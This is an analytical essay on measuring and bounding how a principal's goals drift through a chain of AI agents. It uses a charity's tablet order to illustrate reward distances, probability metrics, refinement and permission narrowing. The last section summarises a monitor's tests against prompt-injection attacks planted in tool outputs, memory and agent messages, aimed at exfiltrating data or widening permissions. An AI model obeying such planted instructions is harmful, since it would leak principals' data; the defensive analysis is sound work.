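The calculation is simple when the task is a single choice. Suppose the charity scores three sellers at 10, 5 and 0, and the search agent scores them at 10, 0 and 5. If the fixed policy picks a seller at random, the first step subtracts the average score, leaving (5, 0, −5) for the charity and (5, −5, 0) for the agent. Dividing each by its length gives about (0.71, 0, −0.71) and (0.71, −0.71, 0). These points are 1 apart, and halving that distance, as Skalse and Abate do so that the scale runs from 0 to 1, gives 0.5. An agent that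 scored the sellers at 100, 50 and 0 would be at distance 0 from the charity, and one that reversed the charity's scores would be at distance 1.

These distances satisfy the triangle inequality, so the direct distance between two points is never greater than the distance by way of a third. Standardization treats each reward function separately, so the assistant's reward is the same point whether the assessor compares it with the charity's or with the procurement agent's. The distance from the charity's reward to the last agent's is therefore at most the sum of the distances at the links. Four links of 0.02, for example, give at most 0.08. The assessor must use the same environment, discount factor and method of standardizing at every link.

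Skalse and colleagues connect this distance to regret, which here is the reward lost by moving from policy π₁ to policy π₂. Write J₀(π) for the average total discounted reward of π on the principal's scale, R₀ for the principal's reward function and Rₖ for the last agent's. For any STARC distance d, there is a positive constant C such that whenever Rₖ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁,

J₀(π₁) − J₀(π₂) ≤ C × (max J₀ − min J₀) × d(R₀, Rₖ).

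The bracket is the gap between the principal's best and worst policies. If π₁ is the charity's best policy and π₂ is the last agent's, the left side is the charity's welfare loss.

There is a matching lower bound. For some other positive constant c, one can always find two policies such that Rₖ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁ and

J₀(π₁) − J₀(π₂) ≥ c × (max J₀ − min J₀) × d(R₀, Rₖ).

A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for small worst-case regret. The lower bound only implies that there is some pair of policies where choosing between them can lead to high regret, and the agent may never face that choice.

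The constants depend on the environment and on which STARC distance the assessor uses. The theorems prove that the constants exist but don't give their values, so a distance of 0.08 does not mean that the charity loses at most 8%. The lower bound can't use the sum of the distances along the chain, because differences between rewards can cancel out. For example, the assistant's reward can differ from the charity's while the procurement agent's matches it, so that both links have a positive distance but the distance between the two ends is zero. To apply the lower bound, the assessor must compare the charity's reward directly with the last agent's.

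STARC distances correlated with regret more strongly than earlier distances did in experiments by Skalse and colleagues. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation was 0.856 for one STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC, an earlier distance that ignores potential shaping but not S′-redistribution. They also tested a simulated robot arm, where they had to estimate the distances by sampling. Two reward functions that rank all policies alike had an estimated distance of about 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, although their true distance is 0. Sampling noise can only push this estimate up. The estimates still put the reward functions in the right order, but four estimates of 0.90 would add up to 3.6, which is more than the largest possible distance and therefore useless to the assessor as a bound.

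An agent may also have to infer its goal from its parent's behavior. Skalse and Abate's analysis of methods that infer a reward function from behavior suggests that a slightly wrong assumption about how behavior reflects preferences can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. Even if the agent predicts its parent's behavior well, an assessor should therefore not assume that their goals are close.

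### Multiplying the fractions that survive

Some losses are easier to express as fractions. If link i keeps a fraction rᵢ = Wᵢ/Wᵢ₋₁ of the value that reached it, the intermediate values cancel and the chain keeps

r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ = Wₖ/W₀.

Four links that each keep 95% of the value they receive leave 0.95⁴, or about 0.815, of the original value. Subtracting 5% of the original value four times gives the additive bound, 0.80. The product is higher because each later link loses 5% of a smaller amount. Over twenty links, the product is about 0.36 and the additive bound is 0.

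Measuring the welfare kept as a fraction requires a utility scale that never goes below zero. If the previous result was worth −10 to the charity, "keeping 95%" of it gives −9.5, which is an improvement. The zero point also can't be arbitrary, because adding the same number to every score changes the fractions. Suppose the charity scores on-time tablets at 100 and late tablets at 60, so late tablets are worth 60% as much. If it adds 100 to every score, late tablets are worth 160 out of 200, or 80%, although its preferences haven't changed. Setting zero at "no tablets" is reasonable for this order, as long as every link in the chain uses it.

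The benchmarks must match as well. Suppose the best possible seller is worth 96 and the procurement agent would have bought from one worth 90, so it scores 94%. The best seller on the shortlist it hands over is worth only 80. The search agent finds one worth 76 and scores 95%, because the assessor compares it with the best seller on the shortlist. Multiplying the two scores gives 89%, but the charity kept only 76 of the possible 96, or 79%. The product is too high because neither score includes the drop from 90 to 80 caused by the shortlist.

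Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) used the same multiplication to explain why firms do not grow without limit. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) recounts that Williamson defined control as the fraction α of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. A hierarchy with n layers has n − 1 links, so if α is the same at each link, the control that reaches the bottom is αⁿ⁻¹. Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed stories and drawings along a line. In one experiment, eighteen people redrew an owl, each working from the previous copy, and the final drawing was recognizably a cat.

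*Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) gives formulas for the model. If every manager oversees s people, a firm with n layers has sⁿ⁻¹ production workers and an output of (αs)ⁿ⁻¹. An extra layer multiplies the workforce by s but output only by αs. Whenever α is less than 1, output per worker falls with each layer until the output from another layer would be worth less than the wages it adds, so the most profitable size is finite.

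Anyone arranging agents in a tree faces a similar choice between width and depth. Reaching a hundred workers takes two links if each manager has ten subordinates, and three if each has five. If each link in the wide tree preserves 90% of the intent, 81% reaches the workers. To match that, each link in the narrow tree must preserve at least 93.2%. This may be achievable, since each manager has fewer subordinates to instruct and check.

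Williamson's model does not explain where control loss comes from. Mookherjee points out that α is given, and that later attempts to derive it from the incentives of workers and supervisors have not fully succeeded. The model also assumes that nobody further down repairs a garbled instruction. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn find this reasonable because an instruction that reaches a manager garbled is unlikely to reach the worker correctly. The assumption seems less certain for AI agents, because a system can easily attach the original request to every hand-off.

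The formula for agent chains in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, is Williamson's model with α equal to 1 − ε. Like Williamson, the book assumes the loss at each link rather than measuring it, and it assumes that every link loses the same share. To test the formula, someone would have to measure the fraction kept at each link in real chains of different lengths and check whether the results follow the predicted curve.

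### When a link magnifies what it inherits

An agent that does well with a correct brief may do much worse with a slightly wrong one. Let eᵢ be the charity's loss after link i. Suppose each link multiplies the loss it inherits by an amplification factor L and then adds up to ε of its own:

eᵢ ≤ L × eᵢ₋₁ + ε, with e₀ = 0.

After one link the limit is ε, after two it is ε + Lε, and after k links it is

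eₖ ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

This equals kε if L is 1, and ε(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1) otherwise. The table shows the limits for ε = 0.02 when the tablet order has a fifth link, from the payment agent to an agent that arranges delivery.

| Links so far | L = 0.5 | L = 1 | L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
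| 5 | 0.039 | 0.10 | 0.62 |

L might be 0.5 if every agent sees the charity's original request next to its own instructions and corrects half of the inherited error on average. The limit then never exceeds ε/(1 − L), or 0.04, however many links the chain has.

L could be 1 if agents copy what they receive. For example, the assistant allows some slack in the delivery date, and each later agent passes on the date it was given with a little more slack.

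An L of 2 can occur when agents build on each other's mistakes. Suppose the assistant specifies the wrong model for a few of the tablets. The procurement agent doubles the waste by adding keyboards that fit only that model and cost as much as those tablets. The search agent doubles it again by adding a service plan that costs as much as the tablets and keyboards together. With a sixth link, the limit in the last column would be 1.26. The charity can lose at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the guarantee would rule nothing out.

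Testing each agent on a correct brief measures ε but not L. All five agents would show a loss of 0.02, and an assessor who added these up would expect a total loss of 0.10, although the chain could lose 0.62. The telescoping sum still works for this chain because it counts the loss each agent adds when working from a brief with any inherited errors included. These losses are at most 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.32, which add up to 0.62.

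To estimate L, the assessor can give an agent a brief that contains a known error. Suppose the agent loses 0.02 with a correct brief and 0.10 with a brief that has already lost 0.04. The inherited error adds 0.08 to the agent's loss, twice the original 0.04, so L is 2 for that error. L may differ for other errors. A delivery date that slips by one day may cause no loss, but if one more day makes the tablets late, the charity loses 0.40. The assessor should therefore test several kinds and sizes of error and use the largest L found, though an untested error could have a larger one.

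Each later link multiplies an earlier error by L, so the value of L determines which agents' errors are most worth reducing. When L is 2, the assistant's error of 0.02 contributes 0.32 of the final 0.62, while the last agent's error contributes only 0.02. When L is 0.5, the assistant's error shrinks to about 0.001 by the end of the chain, so the last few agents matter most.

Economists have disagreed about whether L can be less than 1 in a hierarchy. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn describe a rival to Williamson's model, published by Marris and Mueller in 1980, in which each layer multiplies the message by a factor b and adds an error. Marris and Mueller argued that effective monitoring could bring b below 1, and in their model firms can grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because a copy would have to be more faithful than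 its original. Their objection is convincing if each agent sees only the message from the agent above it. But a search agent that can also read the charity's own request can use it to correct the procurement agent's errors.

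## Bounding how far behaviour shifts in probability

To estimate an amplification factor, an assessor has to guess which errors an agent might inherit. The assessor can instead compare how often the chain produces each outcome with how often an ideal chain would, such as one with a competent human buyer in each agent's place. By this measure, the agents preserve the charity's goal if every kind of outcome is about as likely as it would be with the human buyers.

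The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event. If P and Q are the distributions and o runs over the possible outcomes, it equals half the sum of the separate differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(o) − Q(o)|

Suppose the ideal chain delivers the tablets on time with probability 90% and late with probability 10%, while the real chain delivers them on time with probability 84%, late with 13% and never with 3%. The differences are 6, 3 and 3 percentage points, and the distance is half their sum, 0.06. It would be 0 if the chains had the same probabilities and 1 if they had no outcome in common.

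### Replacing one agent at a time

Treat each agent as a rule that turns an input into a probability distribution over outputs. The input is the full record of the order so far, although the agent may read only part of it. Let εᵢ be the average distance between agent i's output and that of the ideal agent in the same role, over the inputs that an ideal chain would produce. The distance between the real chain and the ideal chain is then at most

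ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ.

To prove this, start with the ideal chain and swap in the real agents one at a time, beginning at the bottom. For the tablet order, this gives five chains:

1. All four agents are ideal.
2. The payment agent is real.
3. The search and payment agents are real.
4. The procurement, search and payment agents are real.
5. All four agents are real.

Chains 2 and 3 differ only in the search agent. The assistant and the procurement agent are ideal in both, so the search agent receives ideal inputs, and its output is ε₃ from the ideal on average. Both chains then use the same real payment agent, which cannot increase the distance, so chains 2 and 3 are at most ε₃ apart. The same reasoning applies to the other three swaps. Because total variation satisfies the triangle inequality, the distance from chain 1 to chain 5 is at most the sum of the four distances.

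If each of four agents deviates from the ideal by at most 0.02 on average, the whole chain therefore deviates by at most 0.08. If each agent stays within 0.02 on every input an ideal chain could produce, not just on average, the limit falls slightly to 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 0.078.

Swapping the agents from the top down also works, but each agent's error is then averaged over the inputs it receives in the real chain. An assessor can use either version, but errors on some other set of inputs, such as a vendor's demonstration orders, don't support either one.

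### Why a later agent cannot widen the gap

The data-processing inequality covers the step in which both chains use the same payment agent. When two input distributions go through the same agent, the output distributions are no further apart than the input distributions were. If the input distributions are 0.02 apart, one can pair runs of the two chains so that the inputs match in 98% of the pairs. In those pairs the agent can produce the same output for both runs, so the outputs differ in at most 2% of all pairs.

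This is consistent with the example of agents that double every loss they inherit. Total variation needs no amplification factor because it counts every difference in full, however small. If an assistant always specifies the wrong model for a few tablets, it never produces the ideal brief, so its brief is at distance 1 from the ideal. The charity has lost only 0.02 at that point, but the distance cannot grow any further.

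The distance also counts differences in wording. Two agents that always phrase the same instructions differently are at distance 1. The assessor can avoid this by requiring the agents to pass on a fixed form, with fields for product, quantity, price ceiling and deadline, and then comparing the fields. The next agent must then see only the form, because otherwise it could react to the wording.

The data-processing inequality also limits what a check at the end of a chain can detect, because later agents can remove the signs of an error but cannot make it easier to detect from their output alone. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) studied this in financial analysis, where a pipeline of language-model agents can turn a checkable figure into confident prose. Without checks, 60.7% of errors survived to the end, and a final check reduced this only to 58.4%. A small distance between two chains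 at the end is therefore reassuring only if the assessor compares outcomes the charity cares about, such as what arrives at the school, since both chains may finish with the message "order placed" whatever is delivered.

### From probability to welfare

If two chains are at distance d, one can turn the ideal chain's odds into the real chain's by moving a probability of d from some outcomes to others. The most this can cost is d times the gap between the best and worst outcomes:

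W(ideal) − W(real) ≤ (max U − min U) × d

The charity's scale runs from 0 to 1, and late tablets are worth 0.6. In the example with a distance of 0.06, the ideal chain is worth 0.96 and the real one 0.918, so the charity loses 0.042, which is below the bound of 0.06.

Four links of 0.02 can lower the average result by at most 0.08 on this scale. But if one possible outcome, such as a leak of donors' bank details, is 1,000 points worse than the best, the limit rises to 80, because a distance of 0.08 allows a leak in up to 8% of orders. If the charity uses a separate safeguard to keep the probability of a leak below one in a million, the limit is about 0.08 for everything else plus 0.001 for the leak.

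### Why errors can grow with the square of the number of steps

The range of utility can grow with the length of the task. Suppose the charity uses the agents for T weekly orders, each worth up to 1, and the agents base each order on the records of earlier ones. If the records are as an ideal buyer would have left them, the agents deviate from that buyer's choice with probability ε each week. The replacement proof limits the distance over the whole period to εT. Since the range is T, the charity can lose up to εT².

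The same growth occurs in imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying an expert's recorded decisions. Ross and Bagnell explain in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the learner's actions affect which situations it meets next, so one mistake can lead to situations the expert never faced. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), Ross, Gordon and Bagnell note that some tasks do reach quadratic growth. In one example, which they credit to Kääriäinen, a program predicts each item in a sequence from the item before. Suppose it errs 1% of the time when it sees the correct previous item. If it has to rely on its own previous prediction instead, their formula gives about 0.52 expected mistakes in 10 items and 1.86 in 20, compared with 0.1 and 0.2 if mistakes did not carry over.

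The remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, trains the learner on situations that its own actions lead to. It lets the learner act, asks the expert what to do in each situation that arises, adds the answers to the training data and trains the learner again. If the learner then errs with probability ε in the situations it reaches, its total loss over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most uTε, where u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time, starting with the first step, so the expert handles every step after the one being replaced. If the replacements started with the last step, the learner would handle those later steps and might never recover from a mistake.

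For 52 weekly orders with ε at 0.001, the quadratic limit is 2.7 orders' worth of welfare. If the assessor measures the same ε on the real chain's own records and u is 2, the limit is about 0.1. The difference depends on whether mistakes can be reversed. An ideal buyer can correct a wrong delivery address the following week, but may be unable to cancel a year's contract with the wrong supplier. In the worst case, u is as large as T, and the limit is quadratic in T again.

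Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that learning from recordings alone need not produce quadratic growth in lost reward. They accept the εT² limit for a given ε, but ask how much reward a learner loses after training on a given number of complete recordings. Their learner uses logarithmic loss, which penalizes it for giving low probability to what the expert did. By analyzing whole runs at once, they prove that the limit on lost reward grows only in proportion to T if the expert's choices are not random, even when every step can earn a reward. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, with total reward scaled to be comparable, the learner's shortfall did not grow as the task became longer.

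This result requires that the candidate policies include the expert's and that all steps share a single policy. If each step has its own policy, growth can be quadratic again. A chain whose developers train every agent separately seems closer to that case, so the charity should not assume the better result applies.

### KL divergence

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions through the logarithm of their ratio:

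D(P‖Q) = Σ P(o) × ln(P(o)/Q(o))

KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so the divergence across several updates can exceed the sum of the divergences for each update. Suppose a developer updates the search agent twice and compares each version only with the one before. The original asks for confirmation before using a new seller 50% of the time, the next version 10% and the latest 1%. With natural logarithms, the two updates have divergences of 0.51 and 0.14, which add up to 0.65, but the divergence from the original to the latest version is 1.61. Total variation distance does satisfy the inequality, and here it is 0.40 and 0.09 for the two updates and 0.49 overall.

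Over a single run, the KL divergence D of the ideal chain's complete record from the real chain's is exactly the sum of the divergences at the links, each averaged over the inputs that link receives in the ideal chain. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between the two records is at most √(D/2).

Adding KL divergences instead of total variation distances can give a tighter bound when a chain has many small shifts in probability. Suppose that, at each of 100 links, an ideal agent chooses evenly between two options, while the real agent chooses one of them 52% of the time. The total variation distance is 0.02 per link, which adds up to a bound of 2. This bound is useless because total variation distance never exceeds 1. The KL divergence is about 0.0008 per link, or 0.08 in total, so by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance for the whole chain is at most 0.2.

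But suppose each agent spends 2% of its time doing something the ideal agent never does, and otherwise behaves ideally. KL divergence then gives a limit of 0.20 for four links, while adding the total variation distances gives 0.08. In the opposite direction, from the real agent to the ideal one, the KL divergence is infinite.

### Bounds on probability ratios

A total variation distance of 0.02 allows a disaster with an ideal probability of one in a million to happen in 2% of orders. The charity can rule this out by requiring that, for every possible output,

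e^(−ε) ≤ P(o)/Q(o) ≤ e^ε.

If ε is 0.02 at each link, no output of a link is more than about 2% likelier than it should be. The probability ratios multiply over a run, so the ε's add. After four links they total 0.08, and a disaster that should have a probability of one in a million has a probability of at most about 1.08 in a million.

The same condition appears in differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person. There, P and Q are the distributions of a published result with and without that person's data. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) shows that no general rule can give a tighter limit than the sum of the ε's if the limit must hold for every output. But the outputs that reach the limit can be very rare. In Steinke's example, which adds random noise to k statistics, an output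 reaches the limit only if all k noise values are positive, and the probability of that is 2^(−k).

Ignoring such rare outputs allows a tighter rule for long runs. It requires P(S) ≤ e^ε × Q(S) + δ for every event S, where δ is a small allowance for failures. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, quote the advanced composition theorem, which combines k steps that each have a ratio bound of ε into an overall bound of

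ε′ = kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ)).

The table compares the two rules for ε = 0.02 and δ = one in a million.

| Steps | Adding the ε's | Advanced composition |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 20.00 | 3.73 |

With these numbers, the theorem gives a better limit only from 29 steps onward, so it doesn't help with a chain of four links. The limit then grows roughly in proportion to √k until k approaches 1/ε², here 2,500 steps, when the term proportional to k becomes important. *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021) makes k < 1/ε² a condition of the theorem.

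Each ratio bound must also hold whatever the earlier steps produced. Kairouz and colleagues let an adversary choose each step after seeing all the earlier results. The charity's search agent must therefore stay within its bound even when it receives a garbled or malicious brief. An assessor who has also measured total variation should keep both figures, because *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) reports that using both can tighten the combined limit.

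*Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) proves that, with high probability, an agent's accumulated distortion over T steps exceeds its expected value by at most an amount proportional to √T. The expected value, and therefore the total, can still grow in proportion to T. If each step adds 0.3 on average, the expected distortion after 400 steps is 120, and the theorem limits only how far a particular run is likely to exceed 120.

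### When the size of an error matters

Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart two outcomes are. It is the smallest average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. If the ideal chain always delivers on day 10 and the real chain always delivers on day 11, their Wasserstein distance is one day, while their total variation distance is 1.

This distance can grow as it passes through an agent, so the assessor needs each agent's Lipschitz constant. An agent with a Lipschitz constant of 2 may turn inputs one day apart into outputs two days apart. Errors then accumulate the same way as welfare losses with an amplification factor.

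*Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) analyzes agents that repeatedly update a number, and assumes a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Under this assumption, existing errors don't grow, but updates keep adding new random errors. The upper bound on the average error after t steps grows as √t, and the bound on the sum of the errors over T steps grows as T^(3/2). The paper also tests sensitivity directly, by changing an input by 15 and recording how far the final value moves.

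Agents that read ordinary language may have no useful Lipschitz constant. Removing "not" from "do not pay before Friday" changes one word and reverses the instruction. The charity's utility can also jump, as it does on the day the tablets become late.

### Choosing a measure

For a short chain with a limited worst case, I would start with total variation. It needs only average errors, and it converts directly into a bound on welfare loss. KL divergence is more useful for long runs in which the agents give slightly different probabilities to the same actions, provided the assessor can obtain those probabilities from the models. Wasserstein distance suits dates, prices and quantities.

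Ratio bounds give the best protection against rare disasters, but they are hard to establish by testing. It would take many millions of runs to check that a one-in-a-million event has not become twice as likely. A hard limit in the payment system is usually an easier way to prevent an overpayment.

An average distance, like an average loss, can hide rare failures that other people may exploit. If the agents mishandle every order for refurbished tablets, and these make up 2% of orders, the average distance may be only 0.02, but someone who discovers the weakness can send nothing but those orders.

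Grouping outcomes can hide failures too. By the data-processing inequality, sorting deliveries into "on time", "late" and "never" can reduce the measured distance but never increase it. Two chains may have the same share of deliveries in each group even though one uses unapproved sellers.

None of these measures can reveal a fault in the ideal chain. If the human buyers in that chain never ask whether a tablet will still receive security updates, agents that also never ask are at distance 0 from it.

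## Refinement and the narrowing of permissions

The distances in the previous section allow every link to drift a little. For some requirements, such as paying only approved suppliers, the charity may want no drift at all. Engineers express such requirements as a specification, the set of behaviors a system may show, where a behavior is a whole run from request to delivery. One specification refines another if it allows only behaviors that the other also allows.

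Suppose the charity allows any run in which 200 tablets arrive from an approved supplier by September 1 for at most $40,000. The assistant tells the procurement agent to use one of eight approved suppliers, spend at most $38,000 and have the tablets delivered by August 25. This brief refines the charity's request, because every run that satisfies the brief also satisfies the request. If the procurement agent then sets a limit of $37,000 but a deadline of August 28, its brief doesn't refine the assistant's, because the deadline is later. The procurement agent's brief still refines the charity's request, so refinement can fail at one link without failing across the whole chain.

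### Two properties that a chain needs

Refinement is transitive, so if every brief refines the one above it, the last brief refines the charity's request, however many links there are.

The second property is monotonicity, which means that replacing one part of a system with a refinement of it refines the whole system. If the search agent may choose from only five of its original eight sellers, and nothing else changes, the chain can produce only runs that it could produce before. Engineers can therefore replace the agents with refinements one at a time. Each replacement refines the whole chain, so by transitivity the final chain refines the original.

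Wright and Hekanaho note that the ordinary ways of combining program steps (running them in order, choosing between them on a condition, and repeating them) are monotonic. These cover most delegation chains, but other arrangements can break monotonicity. Suppose a backup agent may use any approved supplier that the main search agent may not. If someone narrows the main agent's list from eight suppliers to five, the backup agent's list grows from four to seven, and the chain can now make purchases that it could not make before. *Pointfree Factorization of Operation Refinement* cites a finding by Groves that the main operators of the Z schema calculus, a formal notation for building specifications out of smaller ones, are not monotonic either.

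Refinement began as a method for writing programs. *Refinement Calculus* (Back and von Wright, 1997) describes how a programmer starts from a specification and reaches working code through small steps, each of which must preserve the correctness of the previous version. Morgan (1995) describes a calculus that treats specifications and executable code as the same kind of object. Similarly, a delegation chain is a series of briefs that ends in an agent's actions.

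Back points out in *On the notion of correct refinement of programs* that what a refinement preserves depends on what counts as correct. An agent that never orders anything satisfies every prohibition the charity could write, including one against paying unapproved suppliers. The refinement calculus avoids this problem by preserving total correctness, which requires a program to finish and give the right result. The charity's specification should likewise require that the tablets eventually arrive or that the agent report why they can't.

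### Comparing specifications at different levels of detail

The charity thinks of an order as open, placed or delivered, while the agents' records contain searches, quotes and shortlists. *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988) gives a method for comparing two such descriptions. A refinement mapping is a function that assigns a state of the higher-level specification to every state of the lower-level one. For the tablet order, it could assign "open" to every state before the purchase, regardless of which quotes the agents had collected.

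The assessor then checks that each possible step of the lower-level system either leaves the higher-level state unchanged or makes a change that the higher-level specification allows. The assessor must also check that everything the charity requires eventually happens. Most of this work concerns single steps, so the assessor doesn't have to examine every possible complete run.

A refinement mapping may not exist even when the lower-level system is correct. Suppose the charity's specification has the chain select a seller on day 1 and announce it on day 5, but the real chain selects the seller on day 5. An outsider sees the same thing in both cases. But the real chain's state on day 1 contains no seller, so there is nothing to map to the seller in the charity's specification. A mapping may also not exist if the higher-level specification refers to past events that the lower-level system doesn't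 record, or requires more internal steps than the lower-level system takes.

Abadi and Lamport solve these problems with extra variables that do not affect visible behavior. A history variable records what has happened, and a prophecy variable predicts a choice the system has yet to make. They prove that if the lower-level system is correct and the specifications meet three conditions, adding such variables always makes a mapping possible. Lamport and Merz concede in *Prophecy Made Simple* (2020) that the original prophecy variables were difficult to use, and they offer a simpler kind.

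For AI agents, the method needs a record with definite fields, such as the seller, the amount and the payment status, so it can't be applied directly to a paragraph of instructions. It also protects only what the specification defines as visible. If the charity's specification leaves out the messages that agents send to sellers, a chain that reveals donors' names can still be a correct refinement.

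### Constraints survive, but objectives may not

Refinement does not make an agent choose well among its remaining options. Suppose five sellers satisfy the charity's request and are worth 96, 85, 70, 60 and 40 points to it. The assistant removes the first seller from the list, the procurement agent removes the second, and the search agent removes the next two. Every link is a refinement, but the payment agent must buy from the worst seller, and the charity gets 56 points less than it would have from the best.

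As long as at least one option remains, removing options cannot lower the value of the worst one or raise the value of the best one. Refinement therefore guarantees only as much welfare as the worst permitted option provides.

The charity can improve this guarantee by adding a threshold to the specification:

U(o) ≥ t for every permitted outcome o.

With t at 80, only the first two sellers qualify, and every refinement that still allows a purchase keeps the charity's result at 80 or more. The loss compared with the best seller is at most 96 − 80 = 16 points for a chain of any length, whereas the bounds in the two previous sections generally grow with the number of links.

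A high threshold leaves the agents with few options. If both qualifying sellers run out of stock, nothing on the list is permitted, so the specification should allow the agents to stop and ask the charity. It should allow this only when no seller qualifies, because otherwise an agent could stop every time.

Uncertain delivery is another difficulty. A threshold of 80 on the final outcome would rule out every purchase, because no seller can promise that the tablets will never be late. The charity can instead apply a threshold to the expected value of choosing each seller, calculated from agreed delivery odds. With a threshold of 90, seller A would pass at 96 and seller B would fail at 85. The guarantee then depends on those odds being right.

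### Requirements about sets of runs

A rule about the average result doesn't survive refinement in the same way. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) distinguishes trace properties, which each run can satisfy by itself, from requirements on the whole set of possible runs. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, one for each system that a policy accepts, and it can express both kinds of requirement.

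Their examples include response times. "The mean response time in each run is below one second" is a trace property, so a refinement preserves it. "The mean over all runs is below one second" is not a trace property, and a refinement can violate it by removing fast runs, which raises the mean. Similarly, if the charity requires an average of at least 90 points, a refinement could violate that requirement by removing every run with an on-time delivery and leaving only late ones, worth 60 points each.

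Refinement can also remove secrecy. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both 0 and 1 are always possible, so an observer learns nothing about the secret from knowing what the system might output. A system that always outputs the secret bit refines this one, since it does only what the first system was allowed to do, yet it reveals the secret every time.

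Suppose the charity doesn't want sellers to learn its price ceiling. It allows the search agent to open negotiations at any amount from $30,000 up to the ceiling. An agent that always opens at the ceiling follows this rule, but any seller that notices the habit learns how much the charity can pay.

This violates non-interference, the requirement that secret inputs do not affect what outsiders see. One version for systems with unpredictable behavior requires that for any two possible runs there is a third, with the secret inputs of the first and the visible events of the second. Removing the third run breaks this requirement, even though that run was not forbidden.

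Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement is safe for a hyperproperty exactly when every subset of an acceptable set of runs is also acceptable. Observational determinism meets this condition. It requires runs that look the same to an outsider at the start to look the same throughout. The charity can achieve this by fixing every opening offer at $35,000, whatever its ceiling. A breach shows up in a pair of runs, so a tester can place the same order with ceilings of $40,000 and $45,000 and compare the messages to sellers. The messages need a fixed form because a language model may vary its wording even when nothing has leaked.

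### Allowing small violations

Under exact refinement, an order that arrives one day late counts as a complete failure. A simulation distance measures how far the system departs from its specification. It is defined by a game in which one player makes the moves of the real system and the other answers each with a move that the specification allows, without knowing what comes next. Each mismatch has a penalty, such as the number of days by which a delivery is late. In one version, the distance is the smallest total penalty that the second player can be sure not to exceed. It is zero if the second player can always match the first exactly.

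The distance between two briefs depends on the direction in which it is measured. Delivering before the deadline adds nothing to the distance, so the distance from a stricter brief to a looser one can be 0 while the distance in the other direction is positive.

If the costs satisfy the triangle inequality, the distances add along successive refinements:

d(S₁, S₃) ≤ d(S₁, S₂) + d(S₂, S₃).

This holds because the second player can first find a matching move in S₂ and then match that move in S₃, so the total distance is at most the sum of the two distances. For example, if the charity's deadline is day 30 and the assistant's, procurement agent's and search agent's briefs allow days 31, 33 and 34, the three distances are 1, 2 and 1, and the tablets can be up to 4 days late.

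When agents work in parallel, the operator that combines them must also be non-expansive, which means that the error of the whole is no greater than the sum of the parts' errors. If two agents overspend by $200 and $300, and the charity pays both bills, it overspends by $500. But if one agent finds the price of a tablet, another finds the quantity, and the system multiplies the two, a $1 error in the price becomes a $200 error in the bill for 200 tablets. This operator is expansive, so the assessor has to include an amplification factor.

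### Permissions that only shrink

Permission systems apply exact refinement to what agents may do. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) puts a monitor between the agents and their tools. An agent can propose anything, but the monitor, which is ordinary software outside the language model, decides whether the proposal takes effect.

Every agent holds a grant that specifies a purpose, the types of data it may handle, the operations it may carry out, the destinations to which it may send data, and how many further delegations may follow. An agent can issue a new grant only if

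- its purpose is the same as the parent's or a sub-purpose of it;
- its sets of data types, operations and destinations are subsets of the parent's;
- its remaining depth is strictly smaller than the parent's.

The parent's grant must also be active and have a depth above zero. Since the depth is a whole number that falls at every link, no chain can continue forever. If the charity cancels the assistant's grant, every grant below it stops working too, even for an agent that later tries to resume an unfinished task.

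The table shows grants that would follow these rules for the tablet order.

| | Assistant | Procurement agent | Search agent | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | tablets | tablets/buy | tablets/buy | tablets/buy/pay |
| Data | budget, address, bank details | address, bank details | address, bank details | bank details |
| Operations | search, negotiate, pay | search, negotiate, pay | search, pay | pay |
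| Destinations | 12 suppliers | 8 suppliers | 5 suppliers | 1 supplier |
| Further delegations | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The search agent must hold the bank details and the power to pay in order to pass them on to the payment agent. This is risky because the search agent also reads web pages written by strangers. It would be safer for the procurement agent to appoint the search agent and the payment agent separately. The search agent could then recommend a seller but would be unable to pay one.

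Tran-Truong and colleagues tested the monitor on five office workflows, such as summarizing a contract. They placed malicious instructions in three channels (tool outputs, shared memory and messages between agents) and tried three kinds of violation: sending data to an outside destination, widening a grant, and acting after a cancellation. These combinations gave 45 attacks, each paired with a legitimate task. The monitor blocked every attack and allowed every legitimate task. Every attack broke one of the monitor's rules, so this result mainly confirms that the software enforces them.

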